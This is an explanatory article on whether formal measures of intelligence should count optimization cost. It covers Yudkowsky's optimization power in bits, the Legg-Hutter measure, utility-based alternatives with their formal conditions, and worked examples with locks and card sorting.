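# Optimization Cost in the Measurement of Intelligence

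## Achievement and cost: the basic concepts

Optimization is the search for outcomes that rank high by some standard, such as a shorter route or a won game of chess. Several formal definitions of intelligence rate an agent, such as a person or program, by how good its outcomes are. Optimization cost is what the agent uses up to reach those outcomes, mainly computation and trials of candidate solutions. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of intelligence should include this cost.

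A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations. One agent opens it on the millionth try and another on the tenth. If we judge only by the outcome, the two showed equal intelligence, since both opened the lock. The second did far better if we count tries, although it may only have been lucky.

### The parts of a search problem

The *search space* is the set of candidates an agent can choose among, here the combinations from 000000 to 999999. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. The ordering for the lock has two ranks, shut and open, while a route planner's has a rank for every possible journey time.

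The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. If someone spins the dials without looking, every combination is equally likely, and the lock opens with a probability of one in a million. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses these probabilities "in the absence of optimization" to define *optimization power*, which expresses in bits how improbable it is that the baseline would produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. One in a million is about 20 bits, so both agents at the lock score about 20.

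A *query* is one evaluation of a candidate. Each try at the lock is a query, and the answer is either "shut" or "open". Other problems give richer answers, such as a numerical score, a comparison between two candidates, or a gradient. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the score with respect to each variable. If the score is x² + 3y, the gradient at x = 2, y = 1 is (4, 3), so a small step in x raises the score by about four times the length of the step, and a small step in y raises it by three times. The lock has no slopes to follow, because a failed try at 123456 gives no hint about which dial to turn. Optimization theorists call whatever answers the queries an oracle. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) distinguishes a zeroth-order oracle, which returns only the score, from a first-order oracle, which returns the score and the gradient.

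An agent has *black-box access* to an objective when it can query the objective but cannot inspect how it works, like a thief turning the dials of a combination lock. It has *white-box access* when it has the formula or program itself, like a locksmith who has the maker's record of the code. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the example of minimizing the squared distance between x and a fixed point a. If the formula is known, a method can return a without any search steps.

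*Computation* is the work an agent does in processing the information it has. Measuring it requires what Traub (1980), in *Computational Complexity*, calls a model of computation: a list of the permitted steps and the cost of each. If the model counts only multiplications, then multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the usual method has a cost of eight. Queries are counted separately from computation. *Convex Optimization* (2014) counts queries and assumes that computation is unlimited, so an agent that thinks for a year between two tries at the lock has a cost of two queries.

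The last term concerns description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols, for a string s,

$$K(s) = \min \{\, |p| \;:\; \mathcal{U}(p) = s \,\}$$

Here |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and 𝒰 is the reference machine, a fixed general-purpose computer that runs the program. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the example of a string of a trillion zeros. Its complexity is low because a few lines of code can print a zero a trillion times in a loop. The shortest program for a long random string is about as long as the string itself. The definition does not include running time, so the program for the zeros counts as short even though it must take a trillion steps.

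### Difficulty and expenditure

The word "cost" can refer to a problem or to someone's attempt at it. For algorithms, Traub defines algorithm complexity as the cost of one algorithm and problem complexity as the minimum cost over all possible algorithms. He remarks that people outside the field sometimes confuse the two. The same distinction applies to agents. *Expenditure* is the cost an agent incurred to reach its outcome. *Difficulty* is the least cost at which any method in a stated class reaches an outcome as good as the agent's.

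Matrix multiplication shows how the number of operations used by the best known method can fall while the problem's difficulty, the minimum any method needs, stays the same. Traub recounts that until the late 1960s nobody seems to have asked whether eight multiplications were necessary for the 2-by-2 case. Then Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For large N-by-N matrices, his idea reduced the number of operations from about N³ with the classical method to roughly N^2.81, and by 1980 other mathematicians had brought it down to N^2.52. The difficulty was still unknown when Traub wrote, since the best algorithm gave only an upper bound and the only proven lower bound was N². Such gaps are common because one good method is enough to establish an upper bound, whereas a lower bound requires a theorem about every possible method.

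For the lock, the difficulty in queries is known exactly. Carola Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, treats the same problem under the name "Needle": every candidate scores 0 except one, which scores 1. With N candidates, the best possible method needs (N + 1)/2 queries on average, which for the lock is 500,000.5. The reasoning is short:

1. A failed try rules out one combination and gives no other information.
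2. Suppose the owner picked the code at random. Whatever order an agent tries the combinations in, the code is equally likely to come first, second or last in that order, so its average position is (N + 1)/2. Repeating a combination only wastes a try.
3. An agent that tries the combinations in random order, without repeats, achieves this average whatever the code is.

The figure depends on what the agent may know beforehand. For one particular lock, some method happens to dial the right code first, so the least cost is a single query. Doerr proves this for any single known function, and for that reason defines difficulty over a class of problems:

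$$\inf_{A} \; \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathrm{E}[T(A,f)]$$

Here T(A, f) is the number of queries that method A makes on problem f, up to and including the one that hits the best candidate, and E is the average over the method's random choices. The sup is a method's average on the problem in the class 𝓕 where it does worst, and the inf is the lowest of these worst-case averages across all methods in the class. For the lock, 𝓕 contains a million problems, one for each possible code. The difficulty also depends on the class of methods, and the half-million figure holds for agents that can only turn the dials and pull. If the class includes methods that read the maker's record, the difficulty drops to one try.

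The first agent spent about twice the difficulty of the lock, and the second spent one fifty-thousandth of it. An agent can spend less than the difficulty by luck, because difficulty is an average. An agent guessing blindly has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the code within ten tries. Alternatively, the second agent may have already known five of the six digits, which would leave only ten combinations, so ten tries were certain to be enough. In that case, whoever discovered those five digits had done most of the search earlier, and a count of tries at the lock would miss that work.

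A measure of intelligence gives an agent more credit for a more difficult task, since opening a lock with a million combinations is a greater feat than opening one with a hundred. Both agents here faced the same lock under the same rules, so the difficulty was the same. Their expenditure differed, and this may count against the agent that spent more.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known formal definition of intelligence makes no charge for computation. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into the idea that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals across many kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter then turned this into a formula:

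$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The goal lies in the rewards.
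- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^−K(μ) is its weight. Each extra bit in the environment's shortest program halves the weight.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

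One of their examples, slightly adapted, shows how a term of the sum arises. In each round two fair coins are tossed, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total cannot exceed 1. One head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" has an expected total of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for an agent that always guesses "two". Suppose the shortest program for this game were 10 bits long, a figure invented for easy arithmetic. The game's weight would then be 1/1,024, and it would add 1/2,048 to the score of the agent that always guesses "one". Perfect play in a game whose shortest program is 20 bits long would add less than one millionth.

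Because the sum runs over every computable environment, an agent with a narrow skill scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a high reward in the environment that describes chess and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter conclude that it ranks below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

The score doesn't depend on computation because the agent enters the formula only through its rewards. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits while the agent decides. Two agents that would choose the same actions after every possible history get the same score, even if one takes a microsecond over each move and the other a century. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is a mathematical construction that no computer can run. It weighs every computable environment against its experience and plans over all possible futures.

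The number of trials an agent needs, however, can affect its score, because every action uses up a turn and an environment can give smaller rewards for later success. For example, a lock might give a reward of 1/2 if it opens on the first try, 1/4 on the second, and half the previous amount for each further try. An agent that needs ten tries then receives 1/1,024, and one that needs a million receives practically nothing. If the reward is instead 1 whenever the lock opens, both agents receive 1. Trials therefore affect the score only where the rewards depend on them. Legg and Hutter similarly note that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data, but not how efficiently it uses computing resources.

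No program can compute the score exactly, because none can work out K for every environment. The score also depends on the choice of reference machine, which can change how agents rank. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) cites a stronger result, that a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Researchers still use the measure as a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to describe a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, with AIXI at the far end. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, starts from the same formula but replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks.

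Other definitions of intelligence take resources into account. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses this definition alongside Legg and Hutter's. It also reports a 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which Wang's definition was the most widely endorsed of nine, with 56% of respondents agreeing or strongly agreeing. Yudkowsky, in *Optimization* (2008), suggests measuring optimization power and dividing it by the resources used. Legg and Hutter considered resource limits but deliberately left them out of their definition.

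Three questions follow from this disagreement. Are measures based only on outcomes too narrow, since they can rate two agents as equal when one faced a much harder problem or used far more resources? How much do search methods that reach equally good outcomes differ in optimization cost? Should the definition of intelligence include this cost, or should researchers report it separately, alongside an achievement score?

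## Measuring optimization by the smallness of the outcome set

Calculating the optimization power of an outcome takes four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes and rank them from worst to best.
2. Collect every outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved. This *outcome set* includes the achieved outcome itself.
3. Divide the size of the outcome set by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

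In symbols, for an achieved outcome x:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y : y \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

Here Ω is the set of all outcomes, and y ⪰ x means that y is at least as good as x. Suppose an agent gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, a share of 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the fourth-best 1 bit, since each additional bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good. The worst would score 0, because every outcome is at least as good as it is.

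The agent's method appears nowhere in this calculation, an omission that readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained about.

### From counting outcomes to a baseline

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, and it breaks down when there are infinitely many of them. Consider a robot that tidies a room. The room ends up either tidy or untidy, so by counting, a tidy room is one outcome out of two and earns the robot 1 bit, however unlikely the room was to end up tidy without it. The baseline distribution corrects this. Suppose the owner believes that without the robot the room would be tidy with a probability of 1/2048. That is 2 to the power −11, so the robot scores 11 bits. The general formula is

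$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

where p(y) is the baseline probability of outcome y. For a continuous range of outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.

The 11 bits compare the room with the robot to the room without it. An owner who knows the robot will succeed still gives it 11 bits, because the baseline describes what happens without the robot. If the owner learns that a housemate would have tidied up half the time anyway, the score falls to 1 bit. An experimenter could estimate the baseline by setting up the same messy room many times without the robot.

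It is harder to say what leaving out other optimizers would mean. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Alex Altair (2012) asks whether the matter that makes up the optimizer should vanish or stay in place without acting, and what would count as not acting. A reader on LessWrong, the online forum where the article appeared, suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. For a person, that would mean sending random signals down the spinal cord. A paralyzed person would then not score lower merely because their signals cannot raise an arm. Altair objected that random output can do far more damage than no output. A car with random controls swerves and hits things, while a car with no driver stands still, so a parked car would appear to have a skilled driver when compared with the random baseline.

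Abram Demski, another AI researcher, finds the baseline artificial for a different reason. A reader quotes the argument in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures* (2023), by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel. When a friend drives a visitor to the airport, the baseline is a car that turns at random at every junction. The visitor doesn't expect such a car, because they expect to arrive on time even though they cannot predict the turns. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to forget that the driver has a goal and keep every other belief unchanged. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would already need some way of detecting agents. If so, the measure is useful for checking a judgement that something is an agent, but cannot replace that judgement.

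Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work, but the observer needs independent grounds for the preference ordering, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits for an agent that wanted exactly that sequence. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore requires a hypothesis about what an agent wants, and how powerful it is, to shorten the description of what happens by more than the hypothesis's own length. One reader pointed out that even an improbable result can be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer present would have reached at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that there was none, although chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

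Actions usually have uncertain results. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore score an action by the average over its possible outcomes:

$$OP(p, p_a) = \sum_{x} p_a(x)\, OP(x)$$

Here p_a(x) is the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a. A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9 bits. Oddly, an agent that does nothing still scores above zero. If eight outcomes are equally likely and the agent doesn't change their probabilities, its average score is about 1.09 bits.

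### What the ordering leaves out

A ranking contains no information about how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose two lotteries each have eight tickets, six of which win nothing. The top two prizes are $101 and $100 in the first lottery, and $1 million and $1 in the second. An agent that gets the second prize scores 2 bits in either lottery, although it won nearly as much as possible in the first and almost none of the available money in the second. Altair adds that the same can happen at the bottom of the ranking, where an agent that escaped a catastrophe gets no more credit than one that escaped a mild disappointment.

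A *utility function* records these differences by giving each outcome a number. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of the agent's choices. A sensible measure of optimization should therefore not depend on the zero or the unit, but several attempts to bring utility back have failed to meet this requirement.

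### Three attempts to restore utility

Altair looked at how expected utility changes over time. The score should be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Altair also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, on the grounds that optimizers tend to use their gains to improve themselves. The tentative formula divides the rate of change by the current level:

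$$OP = \frac{\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{E}[u]}{|\mathrm{E}[u]|}$$

An agent that raises expected utility by 5 a day from a level of 10 scores 0.5. If we add 90 to every utility, the agent's preferences stay the same but the score drops to 0.05. At a level of zero, the score is undefined. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, the point where an optimizer has no resources left and can do nothing, but conceded that the absolute value felt ad hoc. Alex Mennen, a commenter, proposed a better normalization. It takes the agent's expected utility minus the average over all its options, and divides by the standard deviation across those options. The result is independent of the utility scale's zero and unit, but it varies with which options one lists and is no longer in bits.

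MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the bits by weighting each outcome by its utility. Their formula takes the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from the outcome set. To make the zero irrelevant, it counts utility upward from the worst possible outcome, w:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y) \ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}$$

If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, the best one supplies 3/4 of the total, so reaching it scores 0.42 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits, almost four times as much. This happens because utility is measured from the worst outcome listed, so the three real outcomes become almost equal and the best one supplies only about a third of the total.

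MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula for this sensitivity, but they wrongly say that a bad enough outcome can make the score arbitrarily small. As the catastrophe gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one, 1.58 bits here, and again loses the information about utilities. Another flaw is that the middle of three outcomes always scores zero, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

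John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) starts from coding theory. An efficient code gives short strings to common messages, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". The best code for a probability model M uses −log₂ P(x|M) bits to describe x. Wentworth deliberately chooses a model that is wrong about the current world but assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. If the model assigns high probability to a house, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

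For a finite set of outcomes, any utility function can be turned into such a model:

$$P(x|M) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log_2 P(x|M) = -u(x) + \log_2 \sum_y 2^{u(y)}$$

The last term is the same for every outcome, so each unit of expected utility gained shortens the expected description by exactly one bit. Suppose the lumber has a utility of 0 and the house 3. Their probabilities under the model are 1/9 and 8/9, so their descriptions take 3.17 and 0.17 bits, and building the house shortens the description by 3 bits. The equivalence is exact, but it provides no fixed scale. Doubling the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged, but building the house then shortens the description by 6 bits. Wentworth acknowledges this, noting that each utility function corresponds to a family of models.

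A commenter called localdeity questioned whether optimization always means compression in any useful sense. In localdeity's example, a world takes 100 bits to describe, and a person hates a randomly chosen quarter of its possible states and likes the rest. Satisfying this person reduces the description only from 100 bits to 99.58, even if the hated states are terrible. Wentworth replied that this is how it should be, since someone who likes three quarters of all possible worlds is easy to please. The reply is sound if the measure is of the target's size, but then the measure no longer restores the information about how much is at stake.

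Before this exchange, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) had built a theory of decision-making on the connection between utility and information. The theory treats the resources spent on finding a good action as information costs.

### Six conditions and what satisfies them

After these attempts, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a utility-based measure ought to satisfy and asked whether anything could. Their measure takes three inputs: the baseline p, the distribution p_a that results from the agent's action, and the utility function u. They state six formal conditions:

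- *Continuity*: small changes in the inputs produce only small changes in the score.
- *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- *Invariance under translation*: adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
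- *Strict monotonicity*: of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
- *Convex-linearity*: if the agent tosses a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should provide information expected utility does not, and it should not change because of oddities such as the impossible catastrophe.

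Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, fails three of the six conditions. It isn't continuous, because a tiny rise in one outcome's utility can make that outcome as good as the achieved one and abruptly enlarge the outcome set. It also gives a positive score for doing nothing, as the example with eight equally likely outcomes showed. Finally, it isn't strictly monotonic. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a counterexample with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One action leads to the middle outcome for certain, so its expected utility is 3 and its score is log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another action leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. Its expected utility is only 2, but it scores half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

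Their Proposition 1 identifies every measure that meets all six conditions. Each has the form

$$OP(p, p_a, u) = \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathrm{E}_{p}[u]\big)$$

where α is a positive scaling factor that may depend on p and u. In words, the score is the gain in expected utility over the baseline, in some choice of unit. The proof assumes that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes, and it runs as follows:

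1. Any distribution over outcomes is a mixture of certainties. By convex-linearity, the score of an action is therefore the average of f(x), where f(x) is the score for reaching x with certainty.
2. The function f gives each outcome a number, as a utility function does. By the two invariance conditions, f stays the same whatever zero and unit we use for u.
3. By strict monotonicity, the average of f ranks gambles in the same order as expected utility. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in zero and unit, so f(x) = αu(x) + β with α positive.
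4. The baseline itself must score zero. This fixes β at −αE_p[u], which gives the formula.

Conversely, any continuous formula of this form meets the conditions as long as α adjusts to the unit of u. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest dividing by the utility of one fixed outcome minus that of another, which works only if the agent prefers the first. Dividing by the utility of the best outcome minus that of the worst avoids this problem.

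With that choice of unit, much of Yudkowsky's idea is lost, as the tidying robot shows. Let a tidy room be worth 1 and an untidy one 0. If the room would have been tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, a robot that never fails scores 2047/2048, or almost 1. If the room would have been tidy half the time anyway, the robot scores 1/2. Yudkowsky's measure gives 11 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second, so a large difference in improbability becomes only about a factor of two in the score.

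The result does not prove that no good measure exists. The factor α can depend on the baseline and the utilities in complicated ways, and some clever choice of α might be interesting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the proposition "moderately strong evidence" against that possibility.

One can also reject the conditions. One reader, taking income as the goal, compared a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, though the robbery may be much harder. The reply in defense of the post was that we may want to give credit only for optimization that is useful to the agent. The two sides differ on whether the measure should capture how desirable a result is or how difficult it is to bring about, and the six conditions favor desirability.

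### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested a measure that gives up only convex-linearity. It starts from a notion of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from its baseline, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would produce a result at least as good. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average number of extra bits it takes to describe outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for another distribution q:

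$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

$$OP^{+}(p, p_a, u) = \min_{p' :\; \mathrm{E}_{p'}[u] \,\ge\, \mathrm{E}_{p_a}[u]} D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

The minimum is taken over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the agent's. If the robot also repaints the walls, and the owner doesn't care about their color, the painting adds to the disturbance but not to the score, because a smaller disturbance would have pleased the owner as much. This resembles the distinction between difficulty and expenditure, with disturbance instead of computation. For actions that lower expected utility, the full measure subtracts the least disturbance that would restore it to the baseline.

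To see why convex-linearity fails, suppose the room would be tidy half the time without the robot and three quarters of the time with it. The robot then scores 0.21 bits. If the owner tosses a coin to decide whether to switch it on, the room is tidy five eighths of the time. Convex-linearity would require the coin toss to score half as much as the robot, about 0.10 bits, but the formula gives 0.05. So there is no way to score single outcomes that makes an action's score the average of its outcomes' scores.

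The score also grows without limit as reliability approaches 100%. Against the original baseline of 1/2048, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time scores 6.6 bits, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores about 10, and one that never fails scores infinity. KL divergence is not symmetric, and measuring it in the opposite direction, from p′ to p, would give the perfect robot exactly 11 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that other measures of disturbance are possible, so the infinite score may be a flaw in this choice of measure rather than in Garrabrant's idea.

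The table shows which conditions each proposal meets, according to their proofs. It uses an adapted form of Altair's proposal, which divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility, which must not be zero.

| Condition | Yudkowsky | Utility-weighted | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Invariance under positive scaling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
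| Invariance under translation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | no | no | yes | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Convex-linearity | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Ordering or utility

Altair later came to think that utility was the wrong basis for measuring optimization. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel list this among the reasons their own project might be misguided, since optimization may need only a preference ordering. Utility functions are for choosing between gambles, and many things that optimize don't make such choices. Natural selection, for example, produces better-adapted organisms without weighing a safe mutation against a risky one. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. This definition includes a ball rolling into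 a valley, and agents are a special case. If optimization needs only an ordering, failing conditions about expected utility is not a flaw in Yudkowsky's measure.

The ordinal view works best when a system follows a single predictable path and we look only at where it ends. Over a longer period, a system may move up and down the ordering, and we can't meaningfully average its ranks because an ordering doesn't define the distance between them. Instead, we have to choose a moment at which to rank the system, or use the best, worst or median state along the way.

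Chance creates a more serious problem. Suppose there are four states. One agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best half the time. Another reaches the second-best 99% of the time and the worst 1% of the time. We cannot tell from the ordering alone which agent optimizes more. We can compare them by using a baseline to convert ranks into bits, but the result depends on the baseline. If all four states are equally likely, the first agent scores 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the baseline probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, from best to worst, the first agent scores only 0.74 and the second still scores 0.99. The choice of baseline therefore also determines how much risk is worth taking to reach the best state, which a utility function is meant to specify.

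## Equal bits, unequal difficulty

A score in bits depends on how small a target the agent hit, and some small targets are easy to hit. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of simulated annealing (a random search that gradually accepts fewer steps that make things worse), a random walk and gradient descent. All three can find the lowest point of the same function and get the same score, even though they need very different amounts of computation. The reader thought this made the definition of intelligence "too narrow to be useful".

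That complaint is about expenditure, since the three methods work on one problem. A similar argument compares the difficulty of different problems:

1. How intelligent an agent is depends on how hard its results are to reach.
2. Two results with the same number of bits can differ enormously in difficulty.
3. Therefore the number of bits alone does not measure intelligence.

### Thirty-four cards and a lock

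A shuffled deck of 34 numbered cards can be in any of 34! orders, about 3 × 10³⁸, and only one of these is sorted. With a random shuffle as the baseline, sorting the cards scores log₂ 34!, or 127.8 bits. Merge sort, which sorts small piles and merges them into larger ones, takes at most 141 comparisons of two cards. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 128, because 127 yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish 34! orders. The difficulty therefore lies between 128 and 141 comparisons.

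Opening a lock with a random 128-bit code scores 128 bits, practically the same as sorting the cards. But if the lock shows only whether it is open, the best method needs about 2¹²⁷ tries on average, which would take about 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion tries a second. Each failed try rules out only one code, whereas a well-chosen comparison between cards rules out about half of the remaining orders.

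The two agents have different access to their problems. The sorter can compare two cards, but the agent opening the lock can't test one bit separately. If the sorter had to lay out all 34 cards face down and a judge answered only "sorted" or "not sorted", the sorter could only guess, like the agent opening the lock, and would need about 1.5 × 10³⁸ tries. If the lock showed how many bits of each try were correct, an agent could change one bit at a time and open it within 129 tries. Either change alters the difficulty by a factor of about 10³⁶ but leaves the score the same.

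Yudkowsky used the same point to defend the measure. A reader named Toby had compared two problems, each solved by a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may be the same. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Only the two alternating strings solve the first problem, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. A song scores less because far more strings would qualify. Yet writing a song is much harder than solving the first problem, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating strings seem easy only because Toby can see the rule and think of a short program. He argued that they would be harder to find than a song if the agent tried random strings and couldn't see how the tester worked.

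This is correct. An agent that draws candidates at random from the baseline needs 2^OP draws, on average, to land in the outcome set. Optimization power is therefore the logarithm of the difficulty for blind search, so equal bits mean equal difficulty for that method. The second premise holds once we also consider methods that exploit a problem's structure, as almost every useful method does.

### Is intelligence about difficulty?

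Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, argued in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a deceptive one. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. Widening the range of numbers makes the target a smaller share of the space, which raises the score without making the problem harder. Legg concluded that a very simple program on modest hardware could earn a massive score without being a "powerful mind".

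In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished between the mental effort a problem seems to require, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. The bits measure only optimization power, and intelligence is the efficient use of resources to produce that power. On this reading, Yudkowsky accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that it counts against the measure. Legg still had some grounds for complaint, since the essay introduces the bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind".

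Yudkowsky also doubts that difficulty is a good basis for measurement, because what seems trivial depends on the observer. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader named David argued that climbing a single hill takes less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random draw is equally likely to hit either target. Yudkowsky replied that a program can now play checkers provably correctly from the starting position, so by David's reasoning playing checkers would require no optimization at all. A mind far above the human level might find writing a chess program as easy as people find adding a few numbers, but the program would play just as well. These examples are evidence against measuring difficulty by felt effort. They have less force if difficulty means the least work required by any method in a stated class. For example, sorting 34 cards by comparisons takes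 at least 128 comparisons in the worst case, even for a superhuman mind.

The class must also specify what the agent knows beforehand. Another reader imagined a dull person who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. This person can now achieve more than Einstein could, in a way that would be very hard without the password, but nobody would call this person more intelligent. The first premise should therefore say that difficulty is evidence of intelligence only when we measure it from the agent's own starting point. The argument still holds, because neither the sorter nor the agent at the lock starts with the answer.

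Another question, raised in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures*, is whether optimization power should track difficulty or desirability. A participant who favored desirability argued that a desirable result can indicate how wide a range of options someone had, while a difficult one cannot, because people do not generally aim for difficulty. This is a good objection to rewarding effort for its own sake, but it is weaker if difficulty means the least effort needed to reach an outcome *at least as good*. In the discussion's example, someone who wants only money can do as well as a robber by taking a better-paid menial job, so the robbery earns no extra credit for being hard.

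David suggested scoring an optimizer by its average over a class of landscapes. A method that only walks uphill reaches the top of a single hill but gets stuck on a lower peak in a mountain range, so its average would be lower than that of a method that can find the highest peak, even if both score equally on one easy hill. A method that checks every point in every landscape would still get a perfect score.

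### Exhaustive search and deadlines

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure, had made this objection in 2008: if the score ignores evaluations, time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Tyler repeated it in a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied that the measure already includes these factors indirectly, because it scores the outcome an agent achieves, and an agent that calculates forever achieves nothing. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and the AI uses exhaustive search, it will score zero.

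Tyler largely accepted this but insisted that the resource limits must appear somewhere, since ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different scores. Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a particular system, made up of the agent and its code, hardware and power supply. This answer fails only for someone who wants to rate an algorithm in the abstract.

The six-digit lock shows that this reply only partly works. Suppose two machines run the same exhaustive search with a one-hour deadline. The slower makes 10 tries a second, so it tests 36,000 of the million codes and succeeds 3.6% of the time. Its average score is 0.036 × 19.9, or about 0.7 bits. The faster makes 1,000 tries a second, so it always finishes within 17 minutes and scores 19.9 bits. These scores are sensible measurements of the two physical systems. But both machines run the same algorithm, so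 the scores don't measure how good the algorithm is. Without the deadline, both machines would score 19.9 bits.

A deadline is also only a threshold, so a machine that opens the lock in one second scores no more than one that needs 59 minutes. A deadline doesn't remove the gap between problems either, unless the harder one is out of reach. No real machine has a serious chance of opening the 128-bit lock, so the average score on it is practically zero. But the faster machine can open the six-digit lock and sort ten cards within the hour. Sorting the cards scores 21.8 bits and takes at most 25 comparisons. Opening the lock scores less, although it takes about 20,000 times as many queries.

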